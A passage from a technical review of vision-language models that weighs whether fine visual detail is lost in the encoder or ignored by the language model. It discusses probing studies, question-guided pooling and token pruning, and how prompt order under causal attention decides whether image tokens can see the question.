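The other was an intervention in which Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA's visual tokens. MMVP scores rose as DINOv2's share grew to 75%, although the model became worse at following instructions. Changing the features while keeping the rest of the design is a good test in principle, but they had chosen MMVP's image pairs because their DINOv2 features differ, so the test favoured DINOv2.

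A high similarity score does not by itself show that CLIP lost the detail. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart. More importantly, the score compares whole-image embeddings, while the language model in LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. Two photographs with almost the same whole-image embedding could still differ clearly in the patch vectors around the dog's head.

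### Reading the encoder directly

If the language model is the problem, the encoder's features should do better without it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hidden in plain sight*, using six tasks that need little knowledge beyond what is in the images. They took four vision-language models that Karamcheti and colleagues had released in 2024. All four used the language model Vicuna, but each had a different encoder: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, or a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The encoders stayed frozen, so each full model received the same features that the researchers could read out directly.

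In three of the tasks, one image has a reference dot, another has four lettered dots, and the model must choose the dot that matches. Depending on the task, the match is the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), the same point in the scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The direct readout takes the encoder's feature vector at each dot and chooses the letter whose vector is most similar to the reference dot's.

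To match art styles, the readout compares texture statistics. To find the odd one out among three or four images, it chooses the one least similar to the rest. To judge which of two objects is nearer, Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict depth from the features, but the other readouts needed no training.

They also ran each full model with a blank image. The accuracies for two of the encoders, in per cent, were:

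| Task | DINOv2, readout | DINOv2, full model | DINOv2, blank image | CLIP, readout | CLIP, full model | CLIP, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Object affordance | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Depth order | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
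| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd one out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

Averaged over the four encoders, the full models scored 15 points lower than the readouts on semantic correspondence and 45 points lower on low-level matching. In most cases, they scored about the same with a blank image as with the real one. On the dot tasks, they tended to favour particular letters regardless of the image.

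Fu and colleagues then checked whether the visual information was lost after the encoder. They repeated the readout on the visual tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model, and found no general decline, apart from drops in the final layer on some tasks. Adding vectors to the prompt, tuned on 1,000 examples of the task, helped only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the projector or the encoder. Fine-tuning the language model also reduced its bias towards certain answer letters. On semantic correspondence, about 34% of the original model's answers would have had to change to match the true distribution of letters. That fell to 8% after fine-tuning the language model, but was 39% after fine-tuning the encoder.

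This is strong evidence of neglect on tasks where the readout works, but the readout has an easier job than the full model. It receives the positions of the dots and a comparison rule that a researcher chose for the task, whereas the full model has to find the dots, read their letters and work out what to compare. The encoder's output also doesn't always contain what the task needs, at least in a form the readout can use. On object affordance, the readout's accuracy was 29.5% with CLIP and 24.8% with SigLIP, and guessing gives 25%.

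The models were also early and simple, but Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder with the rest of the model. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found a similar problem in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which it tested on judging how steeply a textured surface slants. Without extra training, the model did poorly, but a linear probe (a weighted sum of the features, fitted to predict a quantity) recovered the slant almost perfectly from every layer of its encoder ($R^2$ of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect).

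Shahgir, Chen and colleagues blame training, which they argue teaches the language model to turn visual information into words, so that it can reason only about things that match concepts it already has in language. A dot on one photograph that corresponds to a dot on another, for example, has no existing name.

### The information-collapse argument

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*. They argue that the standard pipeline discards spatial detail before the language model begins to reason, and that later reasoning cannot recover it. They propose letting reasoning steer the encoding.

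They divide the loss into two parts. Let $z^*$ be an ideal representation, containing exactly the geometry that a task needs. $E(I)$ is what the encoder produces, $P$ is the projector, and $R$ is the best possible attempt to reconstruct the encoder's features from the projector's output. The distance between the ideal and what the language model can recover is at most the sum of two gaps:

$$\lVert z^* - R(P(E(I)))\rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\lVert z^* - E(I)\rVert}_{\text{encoding gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert E(I) - R(P(E(I)))\rVert}_{\text{projection gap}}$$

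This is the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. If small changes in the representation cause only small changes in the answer, the error in the answer is at most a constant times this sum.

An upper bound on error can't show that a model must fail, because large gaps allow large errors but don't guarantee them. So Gao and colleagues add a proposition about information collapse, which assumes that the projector is "semantically contractive", meaning that it brings two images with the same content but different geometry much closer together. They conclude that the projection gap is above zero and that reasoning in the language model can't remove the resulting error.

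The conclusion doesn't follow from that assumption. A projector that divided every number by 1,000 would bring all images a thousand times closer together, but multiplying by 1,000 would recover the features exactly, and the projection gap would be zero. A projector loses information only if it gives two different inputs the same output, or outputs so close that rounding hides the difference. If "collapse" means that, the proposition is true but restates the data processing inequality, and whether real projectors collapse inputs in this way is still an open question.

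Only some projectors destroy visual information. LLaVA's original projector is a single matrix. If it turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, it will almost certainly keep different inputs different, although it may shrink some differences so much that later layers rarely use them. Gemma 3 averages each block of 16 patch vectors into one token, which destroys information because swapping two vectors within a block leaves the average unchanged. Gao and colleagues assume that the projector shrinks differences, but they don't measure it. Fu and colleagues used readouts to follow several tasks through the layers and found no general loss at the projector on those tasks.

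Visual tokens are vectors of continuous numbers, and the language model can attend to them again for each word it writes, although Gao and colleagues also describe it as reasoning in a discrete textual space. They acknowledge that this repeated attention gives the model a form of retrieval, but the question still can't change the features being retrieved.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the proposition. The Turing Eye Test has 490 images of text that people can see but that is hard to describe in words, such as characters made of coloured dots, distorted 3D characters, and words that appear only when a busy scene is viewed at a small scale. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored at or near zero, and giving them 32 attempts at each image barely helped.

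Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned parts of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL separately. Training only the encoder raised accuracy from zero to 87% on the hidden words, 94% on the 3D characters and 87% on the coloured dots. Training only the language model left the scores at 0%, 0% and 0.7%, and training only the projector gave at most 1.3% on any of them.

Fine-tuning the language model worked best for Fu and colleagues, while fine-tuning the encoder worked best for Gao and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from their choice of tasks. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that earlier work had shown vision encoders to be good at, whereas Gao and colleagues chose images that every model failed to read. Neither result necessarily applies to ordinary questions about photographs.

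The encoder that reached 94% still received only the image, not the question, so it had previously lacked suitable training. Every image in a set posed the same task, which let the encoder specialise without receiving a question, but the improvement didn't carry over to held-out tasks in other visual styles. Shrinking the hidden-word images also raised accuracy without any training, so the encoder may already have been able to read the letters at a smaller size.

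### Restoring one token at a time

A different approach is to ask which tokens affect the output. Naren Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, a method that damages a network's input and then repairs one internal value at a time. They began with CLIP, which gives a score for how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They ran the model three times:

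1. On the original image, recording the score $s_{\text{clean}}$ and the vector of every token at every layer.
2. On the image with random noise added, giving a lower score $s_{\text{corr}}$.
3. On the noisy image again, but with one token's vector at one layer replaced by its value from the clean run, giving $s_{\text{patch}}$.

The causal contribution of that token at that layer is the share of the lost score that the repair brings back:

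$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}}$$

If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 under noise and one repair brings it back to 0.27, $\Gamma$ is 0.7. They compared $\Gamma$ with how much the token's patch overlapped the box annotators had drawn around the target. The correlation over 100 examples was 0.062, close to zero. They then applied the method to six vision-language models, including LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL and a Qwen model, with two other ways of damaging the image. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Single tokens could still matter a great deal. In the Qwen model under blur, the most influential token had an average $\Gamma$ of 0.80.

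The overlap measure is poorly suited to this purpose. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together, so a patch lying entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. In one of its main examples, the paper presents a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as barely touching the target, but that token could lie completely inside it. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, so the mismatch is real in some cases, but the measure makes it hard to tell how common it is.

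Even a reliable mismatch wouldn't show that the encoder had lost anything, because each layer of a vision transformer moves information between patches. A token over the sky may hold information about the lady's shirt. The finding matters more for methods that keep only the tokens over the relevant region, since they could discard information that the encoder has stored elsewhere.

The same paper includes a puzzle in which the model must follow one of several tangled strings from end to end. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the strings were different colours than when they were all one colour. The authors suggest that the encoder breaks up the continuous line, but they treat this as a hypothesis because poor reasoning in the language model could produce the same errors.

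### How to tell loss from neglect

One test is to train a probe to answer the question from a frozen encoder's features. If it succeeds, the detail is there, unless the probe has only learned which answers are common. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) checks for this in 14 encoders, including those inside Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones.

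A probe's failure is much harder to interpret than its success. In the slant experiment, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL's raw patch vectors, before the first transformer layer, recovered almost nothing about slant ($R^2$ of 0.03), but a linear probe one layer later recovered nearly everything. That layer received no other information about the image, so the patch vectors must already have contained the slant information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

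Researchers can also replace one part of the system with a perfect substitute. In *An experimental study of the vision-bottleneck in VQA*, Marza, Antipov and colleagues (2022) gave the object-based question-answering model of Anderson and colleagues the true objects needed for each question instead of an object detector's guesses. The model's answers improved greatly. They called vision the bottleneck, but the substitution also removed everything irrelevant to the question, so the model no longer had to select the relevant objects.

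*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests perception and reasoning separately on a task where a model must work out a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Either the model receives the images' true attributes and does the reasoning, or it reads the attributes and a solver does the reasoning perfectly. Faulty reasoning was the larger problem for Qwen3-VL and most versions of Gemma 4. But the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did better with true attributes (0.849) than with perfect reasoning (0.793), so perception was at least as serious a limit for that model. This method can't show whether a misread attribute was lost in the encoder or ignored by the language model, because the model's reading of the attributes passes through the language model.

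The remedy depends on why the detail is missing. If an encoder never learned to represent it, the simplest remedy is to train the encoder better. *un²CLIP* (2025) does this by fine-tuning CLIP to capture more visual detail, which raised its average score on MMVP-VLM. The encoder still doesn't use the question, so its features can be reused across questions. If the detail is lost because many patches have to share one token, the options are using more tokens, cropping the image more closely, or using the question to select what the token keeps. The case for question-conditioned encoding is clearest in this second situation.

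If the language model receives a detail but ignores it, the remedy is to train the language model or direct its attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used attention in the model's deeper layers to locate relevant regions, then masked the input to highlight them. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. *MM-OPD* (2026) describes a later failure, in which models write down the correct visual fact while reasoning but then base their answer on a distracting one.

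A question-conditioned encoder might also help when the language model ignores a relevant detail, by making that detail stand out more strongly in the tokens. Better answers from such an encoder therefore don't prove that the original encoder had lost anything.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could take the questions that a question-blind model gets wrong and train a probe that receives both the question and all of the model's visual tokens. If the probe succeeds on new images, the tokens contained the detail and the language model failed to use it. If even a large, well-trained probe fails, they could train a question-conditioned encoder that produces the same number of tokens, and probe those tokens in the same way. If the new probe answers questions that the old one couldn't, conditioning on the question probably preserved information that the blind encoder had dropped.

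That comparison needs two controls. The first is an encoder that receives the same extra training without the question, because Gao and colleagues' results show how much encoder training can achieve alone. The second is the conditioned encoder run on a blank image, because the encoder's tokens may carry enough of the question for a probe to guess the usual answer.

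## Weighting and selecting finished visual features by the question

If the encoder's features contain the right detail but the language model overlooks it, a designer can leave the encoder unchanged and use the question to weight its finished features. This is the oldest form of top-down attention in models that answer questions about images. It needs only one run of the encoder per image. It can also reduce the number of visual tokens, so most recent work on it is about speed.

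### Scoring regions and averaging them

The model of Anderson and colleagues begins with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws boxes around likely objects. The detector keeps every box it is confident enough about, up to 100 per image, and averages the features inside each box into one vector of 2,048 numbers. (Simply keeping the top 36 boxes worked almost as well.) The question plays no part until a separate network turns it into a single vector $q$. The model then combines $q$ with the region vectors $v_i$:

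$$a_i = w^T f([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(a), \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

$[v_i, q]$ means the two vectors joined end to end, $f$ is a small learned layer, and $w$ is a learned vector that reduces the layer's output to one score per region.

Suppose the detector finds a sign, a door and a bicycle in a photograph of a shop front, and someone asks whether the shop is open. The model might score these regions 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For simplicity, let each region have a vector of two numbers, (10, 0) for the sign, (0, 10) for the door and (10, 10) for the bicycle. The weighted sum is then about (7.6, 3.3). For a question about the bicycle, the scores might be 0, 1 and 2, and the sum would be about (7.6, 9.1). The model therefore has different information to answer each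 question from, although the three region vectors are the same.

Finally, the model multiplies transformed copies of $q$ and $\hat{v}$ entry by entry and uses the result to score 3,129 possible answers.

Anderson and colleagues tested the model on VQA v2, a benchmark with 1.1 million questions about photographs. Models could do well on its predecessor by guessing common answers, so VQA v2 pairs similar images that have different correct answers to the same question, as Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, explain. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

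| Visual features | Yes/no | Number | Other | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average of the whole image, no weighting | 76.0 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| 14 × 14 grid, weighted | 76.6 | 36.2 | 49.5 | 57.9 |
| 7 × 7 grid, weighted | 77.6 | 37.7 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| Object regions, weighted | 80.3 | 42.8 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

Weighting the cells of a 7 × 7 grid added 3.1 points, and replacing the grid with object regions added another 3.8. The second gain can't be attributed to the question, because the detector never receives it. The regions also benefited from extra training, since the detector had learned to recognise 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. Even the first gain may not be entirely due to the question, because some of it may have come from ignoring dull parts of the picture. The comparison doesn't include a version with weights computed from the image alone, which would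 have shown how much.

An ensemble of 30 such models scored 70.3% on the official test and won the 2017 VQA Challenge. Current language models do something similar in every attention layer, where text tokens take weighted averages of the visual tokens.

### Two signs with the same vector

Suppose the encoder gives an "OPEN" sign and a "CLOSED" sign the same vector, perhaps because it blurs the lettering. The model then gives the same answer whichever sign hangs in the window. If both signs appear in one photograph, they get equal scores, because a score depends only on $v_i$ and $q$. Setting the weights by hand wouldn't help, because giving one sign a weight of 1 and the other 0 passes on the same vector whichever sign gets the 1.

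Averaging can also lose information that the region vectors contain. If the detector found three identical bicycles and nothing else, each would get a weight of one third, and the average would equal the vector for one bicycle. This may partly explain why the model got only 42.8% on number questions, even with object regions.

### Compressing features with the question in view

Taking several averages loses less than taking one. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, used a module called the Q-Former, which they took from an earlier model, BLIP-2, and gave access to the question. It works as follows:

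1. A frozen vision transformer encodes the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, with patches 14 pixels wide, that gives 256 patches.
2. The Q-Former starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, which are the same for every image. In its self-attention layers, these vectors exchange information with the words of the question.
3. In its cross-attention layers, the learned vectors supply the queries, and the encoder's finished features supply the keys and values. Each learned vector therefore gathers its own weighted average of the image.
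4. A linear map turns the results into visual tokens, and the language model receives them together with the question.

BLIP-2 leaves the question out of step 2, so its visual tokens are the same for every question. Dai and colleagues measured what the question contributes by removing it from the Q-Former while still giving it to the language model. With the language model FlanT5-XL, the score fell from 70.4 to 63.4 on ScienceQA, which contains school science questions, and from 32.7 to 25.1 on VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs. With Vicuna-7B, it fell from 52.2 to 36.8 on the video benchmark iVQA, but only from 49.2 to 48.2 on GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations.

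Dai and colleagues attribute the gains to the question directing the Q-Former to informative parts of the image. But they trained only the Q-Former and kept the language model frozen, and the Q-Former's output serves as a kind of learned prompt for the language model. The gains could therefore come from the Q-Former using the question to signal what sort of answer the task calls for, without selecting anything in the image. Giving the Q-Former and the language model different questions about the same image would help separate the two explanations.

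### Pooling by a caption

Softmax weights always add up to one, even when nothing in the image is relevant. Scores of −2, −3 and −4 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, dealt with this in a model that matches images with captions. Its encoder produces a vector for every patch, and a pooling layer then combines them using the caption:

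$$v^{\text{tc}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{t\,W_q\,(V W_k)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_v$$

Here $t$ is a single vector for the caption, $V$ holds the patch vectors, and the $W$ matrices are learned. The pooling layer also adds an empty token made of zeros, which has a score of 0. If three patches scored −2, −3 and −4, the empty token would get 83% of the weight and add nothing to the sum.

Text-conditioned pooling makes it easy for a model to learn a shortcut during contrastive training, which uses both matched and mismatched image-caption pairs. To form a mismatched pair, an earlier method, DreamLIP, in effect pools a photograph of a dog using a caption about a bicycle, then compares the result with the caption about the dog. The network can recognise the mismatch from the difference between the two captions, without using the photograph. FLAIR instead compares the pooled vector with the same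 bicycle caption that guided the pooling. Matched pairs also use one caption for both steps, so the network has to use the photograph to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones.

Replacing ordinary whole-image matching with this pooling raised accuracy at finding the right image for a caption from 28.3% to 32.0% on the COCO dataset. The gain was far larger on segmentation, where the model labels each part of an image. On the VOC20 benchmark, the score for overlap with the correct areas rose from 3.1 to 36.9.

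The segmentation test doesn't use the pooling layer. It compares each patch vector directly with the class names. The encoder that produces those vectors receives only pixels, so much of the benefit came from training that encoder better.

### How few tokens are enough

Question-guided compression ought to matter most when the token budget is tiny. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, asked how small the budget should be. They trained models that reduced CLIP's 576 visual tokens to as few as one, using language models of several sizes, and fitted a formula to the average error on nine benchmarks:

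$$Y(N, T) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{B}{T^{\beta}} + D$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $D$ is the error that remains however large $N$ and $T$ are. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.077$ and $\beta = 0.015$. Halving the language model's parameters therefore raises the removable part of the error by about 5.5%, while halving the tokens raises it by about 1%.

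If the prompt's text is already cached, either change halves the language model's computation. For a fixed amount of computation, it is then best to use the largest language model that fits, with a single visual token. With 50 uncached text tokens, the best number of visual tokens rises to about 16.

The result reverses for reading text in images, where $\alpha$ was 0.029 and $\beta$ was 0.048. By these figures, cutting the tokens from 576 to one raises the removable error by about 10% on the general benchmarks and 36% on the text benchmarks.

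Li and colleagues then built a compressor that uses the question. It takes the language model's final hidden state for the question, converts it with a linear map and adds the result to every patch vector. A learned convolution shrinks the grid of patches, and each of the remaining vectors gathers information by cross-attention from the part of the image it covers. They also trained the compressor without the question, and the language model with no visual tokens at all. All the models in this table use the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna:

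| Visual tokens | GQA | MMBench | POPE | ScienceQA | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| 1, compressed with the question | 53.5 | 59.4 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| 1, compressed without the question | 53.6 | 57.5 | 80.6 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| 0 | 37.7 | 21.0 | 45.4 | 63.6 | 41.7 | 44.4 |

The question made little difference here, although Li and colleagues consider question-based compression necessary at such extremes. Including the question raised the score by 1.9 points on MMBench, a test of general visual skills, and lowered it by 1.5 on VizWiz. The effect was also small and mixed with four and 16 tokens.

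According to the capacity argument, the question should help most at the smallest token budget, but even one visual token for this language model is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can hold a lot of information relative to what the questions in these benchmarks require. Some of the benchmarks also barely test vision. On ScienceQA, one visual token did better than 576, and on VizWiz it did no better than no visual tokens.

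How the question enters the compressor may matter too. Li and colleagues reduce it to one vector and add that vector equally to every patch. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) examined another method that represents the whole question as one vector, and found that it tended to highlight vague areas of background and miss fine detail. The method also worked poorly when the question was about an object that wasn't in the image.

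### Deleting tokens

Pruning keeps some visual tokens unchanged and deletes the rest. FastV, a widely used method, ranks the tokens by the attention they receive in an early layer of the language model and drops the lowest-ranked ones. If it can keep only one token, it might keep the shop sign's vector and delete those of the door and the bicycle. The sign's features aren't mixed with the others, but if the ranking is wrong, pruning may delete the information needed to answer the question.

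Deleting visual tokens saves a lot of time, but less than the number of deleted tokens suggests, partly because the encoder still has to process every patch. In *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs*, Zou, Lu and colleagues (2025) deleted 90% of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens before they reached the language model, and the time per answer fell from 0.334 to 0.176 seconds.

Removing irrelevant tokens can also make answers more accurate. In *AVAM*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested questions about several images at once, ranking the visual tokens by similarity to each image's caption. As they reduced the share of tokens kept from 100% to 20%, accuracy first rose and then fell. This is only indirect evidence for selecting by the question, because a caption can name things that the question leaves out. Their full method uses the question when an image has no caption, and it keeps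 one continuous box around the best-matching area instead of scattered tokens.

*Blink* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds tokens instead of removing them, by enlarging the region that currently gets the most attention inside LLaVA-1.5. It drops the extra tokens when attention becomes less concentrated. Scores rose only slightly, from 64.60 to 64.69 on MMBench and from 61.93 to 61.98 on GQA.

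High attention is a poor guide to which visual tokens a model needs. Zou and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens with similar features often get similar scores, so when only a few tokens are kept, many are near-duplicates. FastV's scores also favoured tokens near the beginning and end of the sequence, which correspond to the top and bottom of the image. Deleting tokens at random beat FastV on more than half of their benchmarks, although it failed on TextVQA, where the answer may be a small piece of text in the image.

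HoloV ignores the question. It divides the image into sections, gives each a share of the tokens it keeps, and favours tokens that are varied as well as salient in the encoder. With 64 of 576 tokens left, LLaVA-1.5 kept 95.8% of its original performance under HoloV and 76.7% under FastV. On Qwen2.5-VL at the same pruning rate, HoloV's advantage largely disappeared for reading text, with TextVQA accuracy falling from 84.8% to 61.8% under HoloV and 60.3% under FastV.

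*When Attention Collapses* (2026) traced the duplicate tokens to the vision encoder, where similar tokens receive increasingly similar attention scores in deeper layers. *RI-Prune* (2026) found that, on questions about several images, FastV and VisionZip preserved the evidence for the answer only slightly better than random deletion did. Methods that choose tokens for diversity avoid the duplicates, and *FP-Prune* (2026) argues for these methods by estimating how much information the remaining tokens retain.

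### Whether the attention scores follow the question

The random-deletion result suggests that early attention scores may have little to do with the question. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Text Matters*, using 300 images from each of four benchmarks and two questions per image. They divided each image into eight regions, hid one region at a time, and ranked the regions' importance to each question by how much hiding each one lowered the probability of the correct answer.

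They then compared that ranking with the attention from the text tokens to each region, once with the matching question and once with the other question about the same image. If the attention only tracked conspicuous regions, swapping the questions would make no difference. Swapping them made little difference in early layers, but in the middle of the language model the matching question's attention picked out the important regions much better. FastV therefore uses attention scores from layers where they don't yet reflect the question well.

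One pruning method removes visual tokens in two stages, and only the second uses the question. To cut 1,000 visual tokens to 200, it first keeps the 360 with the highest attention in the vision encoder. Halfway through the language model, it keeps the 200 of these that get the most attention from the text. At this rate of pruning, Qwen3-VL-4B retained 90.9% of its original performance, averaged over eight benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for the best of five earlier methods.

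Accuracy fell much more on dense images than it did on average. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, it fell from 82.9% to 71.2% with 80% of the tokens deleted and to 55.7% with 90% deleted. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, it fell only from 46.2% to 45.1% and 44.1% at the same deletion levels.

*LearnPruner* (2026) also removes redundant tokens after the encoder and question-irrelevant ones in the middle of the language model. However, the best layer for judging which tokens matter depends on the task. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) ran LLaVA-NeXT in full and recorded the attention in each layer, then used each layer's scores to choose the 11.1% of visual tokens to keep from the start of a second run. With the best layer for each benchmark, performance stayed close to the original. This is an upper estimate, since a real system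 would have to know the best layer in advance and get its scores without the full run.

Even selecting by good scores can keep the wrong part of an image, because the words in a question often match a different part from the one that contains the answer. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, SparseVLM, which uses the text to choose tokens, kept the area of an infographic that supports the phrase "I was the victim" but lost the number that went with it. Another method failed for the opposite reason. It ignored the question, so it kept the prominent features in a photograph of a calculator and deleted the brand name needed for the answer.

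### What one-way fusion allows and rules out

The encoder runs only once per image, but the language model's cache is harder to reuse when the question selects the tokens. In the earlier example of 9,216 visual tokens and twenty questions of ten tokens each, the language model processed 9,416 tokens in total because the visual tokens stayed in the cache. If each question is used to choose 10% of the visual tokens before the language model, the model has to process a new set of about 922 for every question, or 18,640 tokens in all. Pruning by the question therefore takes less processing only for fewer than about ten questions per image. With pruning that ignores the question, as in HoloV, the language model processes 1,122 tokens for all twenty questions, because the same selection stays in the cache.

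The best argument for using the question at this stage applies to projectors that average many patches into one token, as Gemma 3's does. If the weights depended on the question, the two patches that show a rail could dominate an average of 16 without any change to the encoder.

A later stage can also strengthen a faint signal. Suppose the vectors for the "OPEN" and "CLOSED" signs differ by 0.01 in a single entry. A plain weighted average leaves that difference tiny, but a learned layer that receives the question, such as the Q-Former, could multiply the entry by 100 when asked whether the shop is open. If the two vectors are identical, multiplying can't separate them, and one-way fusion can't use the question to make them differ because the image has already been encoded.

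## How prompt order decides whether image tokens can see the question

After the encoder produces the visual tokens, each layer of the language model updates them along with the words. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training versions of LLaVA whose visual tokens could no longer gather information from other tokens inside the language model, although words could still attend to them. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 39.3% to 24.9% on two vision-heavy benchmarks and from 27.4% to 10.7% on five benchmarks of charts and text in images. With 7 billion parameters, both averages fell by 4.2 points.

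So the language model does some visual processing of its own, more in small models than in larger ones. Even if the encoder never receives the question, the question could still guide this processing, depending on the attention mask and the order of the prompt.

### What the causal mask allows

Suppose a photograph of a traffic light yields three visual tokens, one for each lamp, and the question "Which lit?" yields two text tokens. The model produces its answer from the last position in the prompt. Under a causal mask, each token can gather information only from the tokens listed here:

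| Token | Image first, then question | Question first, then image |
|---|---|---|
| red lamp | red | which, lit, red |
| amber lamp | red, amber | which, lit, red, amber |
| green lamp | red, amber, green | which, lit, red, amber, green |
| "which" | red, amber, green, which | which |
| "lit" | red, amber, green, which, lit | which, lit |
| answer position | everything | everything |

When the image comes first, the question doesn't appear in any of the lamps' rows. The first layer computes the green lamp's new vector from the three lamps alone. The second layer uses the first layer's outputs for those lamps, which contain nothing about the question, and the same is true of every later layer. If the user asks "How many lamps?" instead, each layer of the language model therefore produces exactly the same vectors for all three visual tokens as it did before.

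In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on a photograph of a living room with a sleeping cat and a television showing football. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B either what sport was on or what the cat was doing, and compared the image tokens' vectors under the two questions. The cosine similarity was 1.000 in every layer when the image came first, but fell with depth to 0.825 in the final layer when the question came first.

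*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual training order as the system prompt (the fixed instructions that open a conversation), then the image, then the question. The system prompt can affect the visual tokens, but it is the same for every question, so a system can still cache the visual tokens. A token meant to combine image and text has to come after both, like the special token that *Directed-Tokens* (2025) puts at the end of the prompt.

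Putting the question first lets the visual tokens for the lamps use the question, but question tokens such as "which" and "lit" can no longer use the image. The right-hand column of the table shows this trade-off.

### Question-first prompts score lower

A person who knows the question before looking at a picture can look for the answer, so one might expect question-first prompts to work better. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this with five open models, moving the question and leaving everything else in the prompt unchanged. They used three benchmarks:

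- NaturalBench has 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions. The model has to answer both questions about both images, and gets credit for the group only if all four answers are right. Guessing would earn about 6%.
- Winoground has 400 groups, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog". Again, all four answers in a group must be right.
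- POPE has 9,000 yes/no questions about whether a particular object is in the image. Always answering "yes" scores 50%.

The table gives NaturalBench scores in per cent. For the other two benchmarks, it gives the points gained by moving the question from before the image to after it.

| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, question last | Gain on POPE | Gain on Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
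| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Four of the five models did worse on every benchmark when the question came first. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. The fifth model, Gemma 3, showed no clear difference. It is the largest of the five and the only one whose language model lets all the visual tokens of an image attend to one another, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these differences, if either, explains its result.

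Group scoring makes the gap look larger than it is for a single question. When each answer is counted separately, Qwen3-VL scored 75.3% on NaturalBench with the question first and 79.2% with it last. On 2,000 open-ended questions from VQA v2, it scored 81.1% with the question first and 83.4% with it last.

Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, tested more image positions on seven models and six multiple-choice datasets, taking each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. Mean accuracy was 70.8% with the image at the start, 70.9% with it between the instruction and the question, 67.4% with it between the question and the options, and 52.2% with it after the options. The Qwen models lost much less accuracy than the others, falling from 74.5% to 64.8% between the first and last positions, while the other three models fell from 65.8% to 35.3%.

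In Zhang's third position, the image comes between the question and the options, so the visual tokens can use the question. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the image first, so making the visual tokens depend on the question didn't help on average. Accuracy fell much more when the options also came before the image, so having some of the text after the image seems to matter a great deal.

### What the question does to the visual tokens

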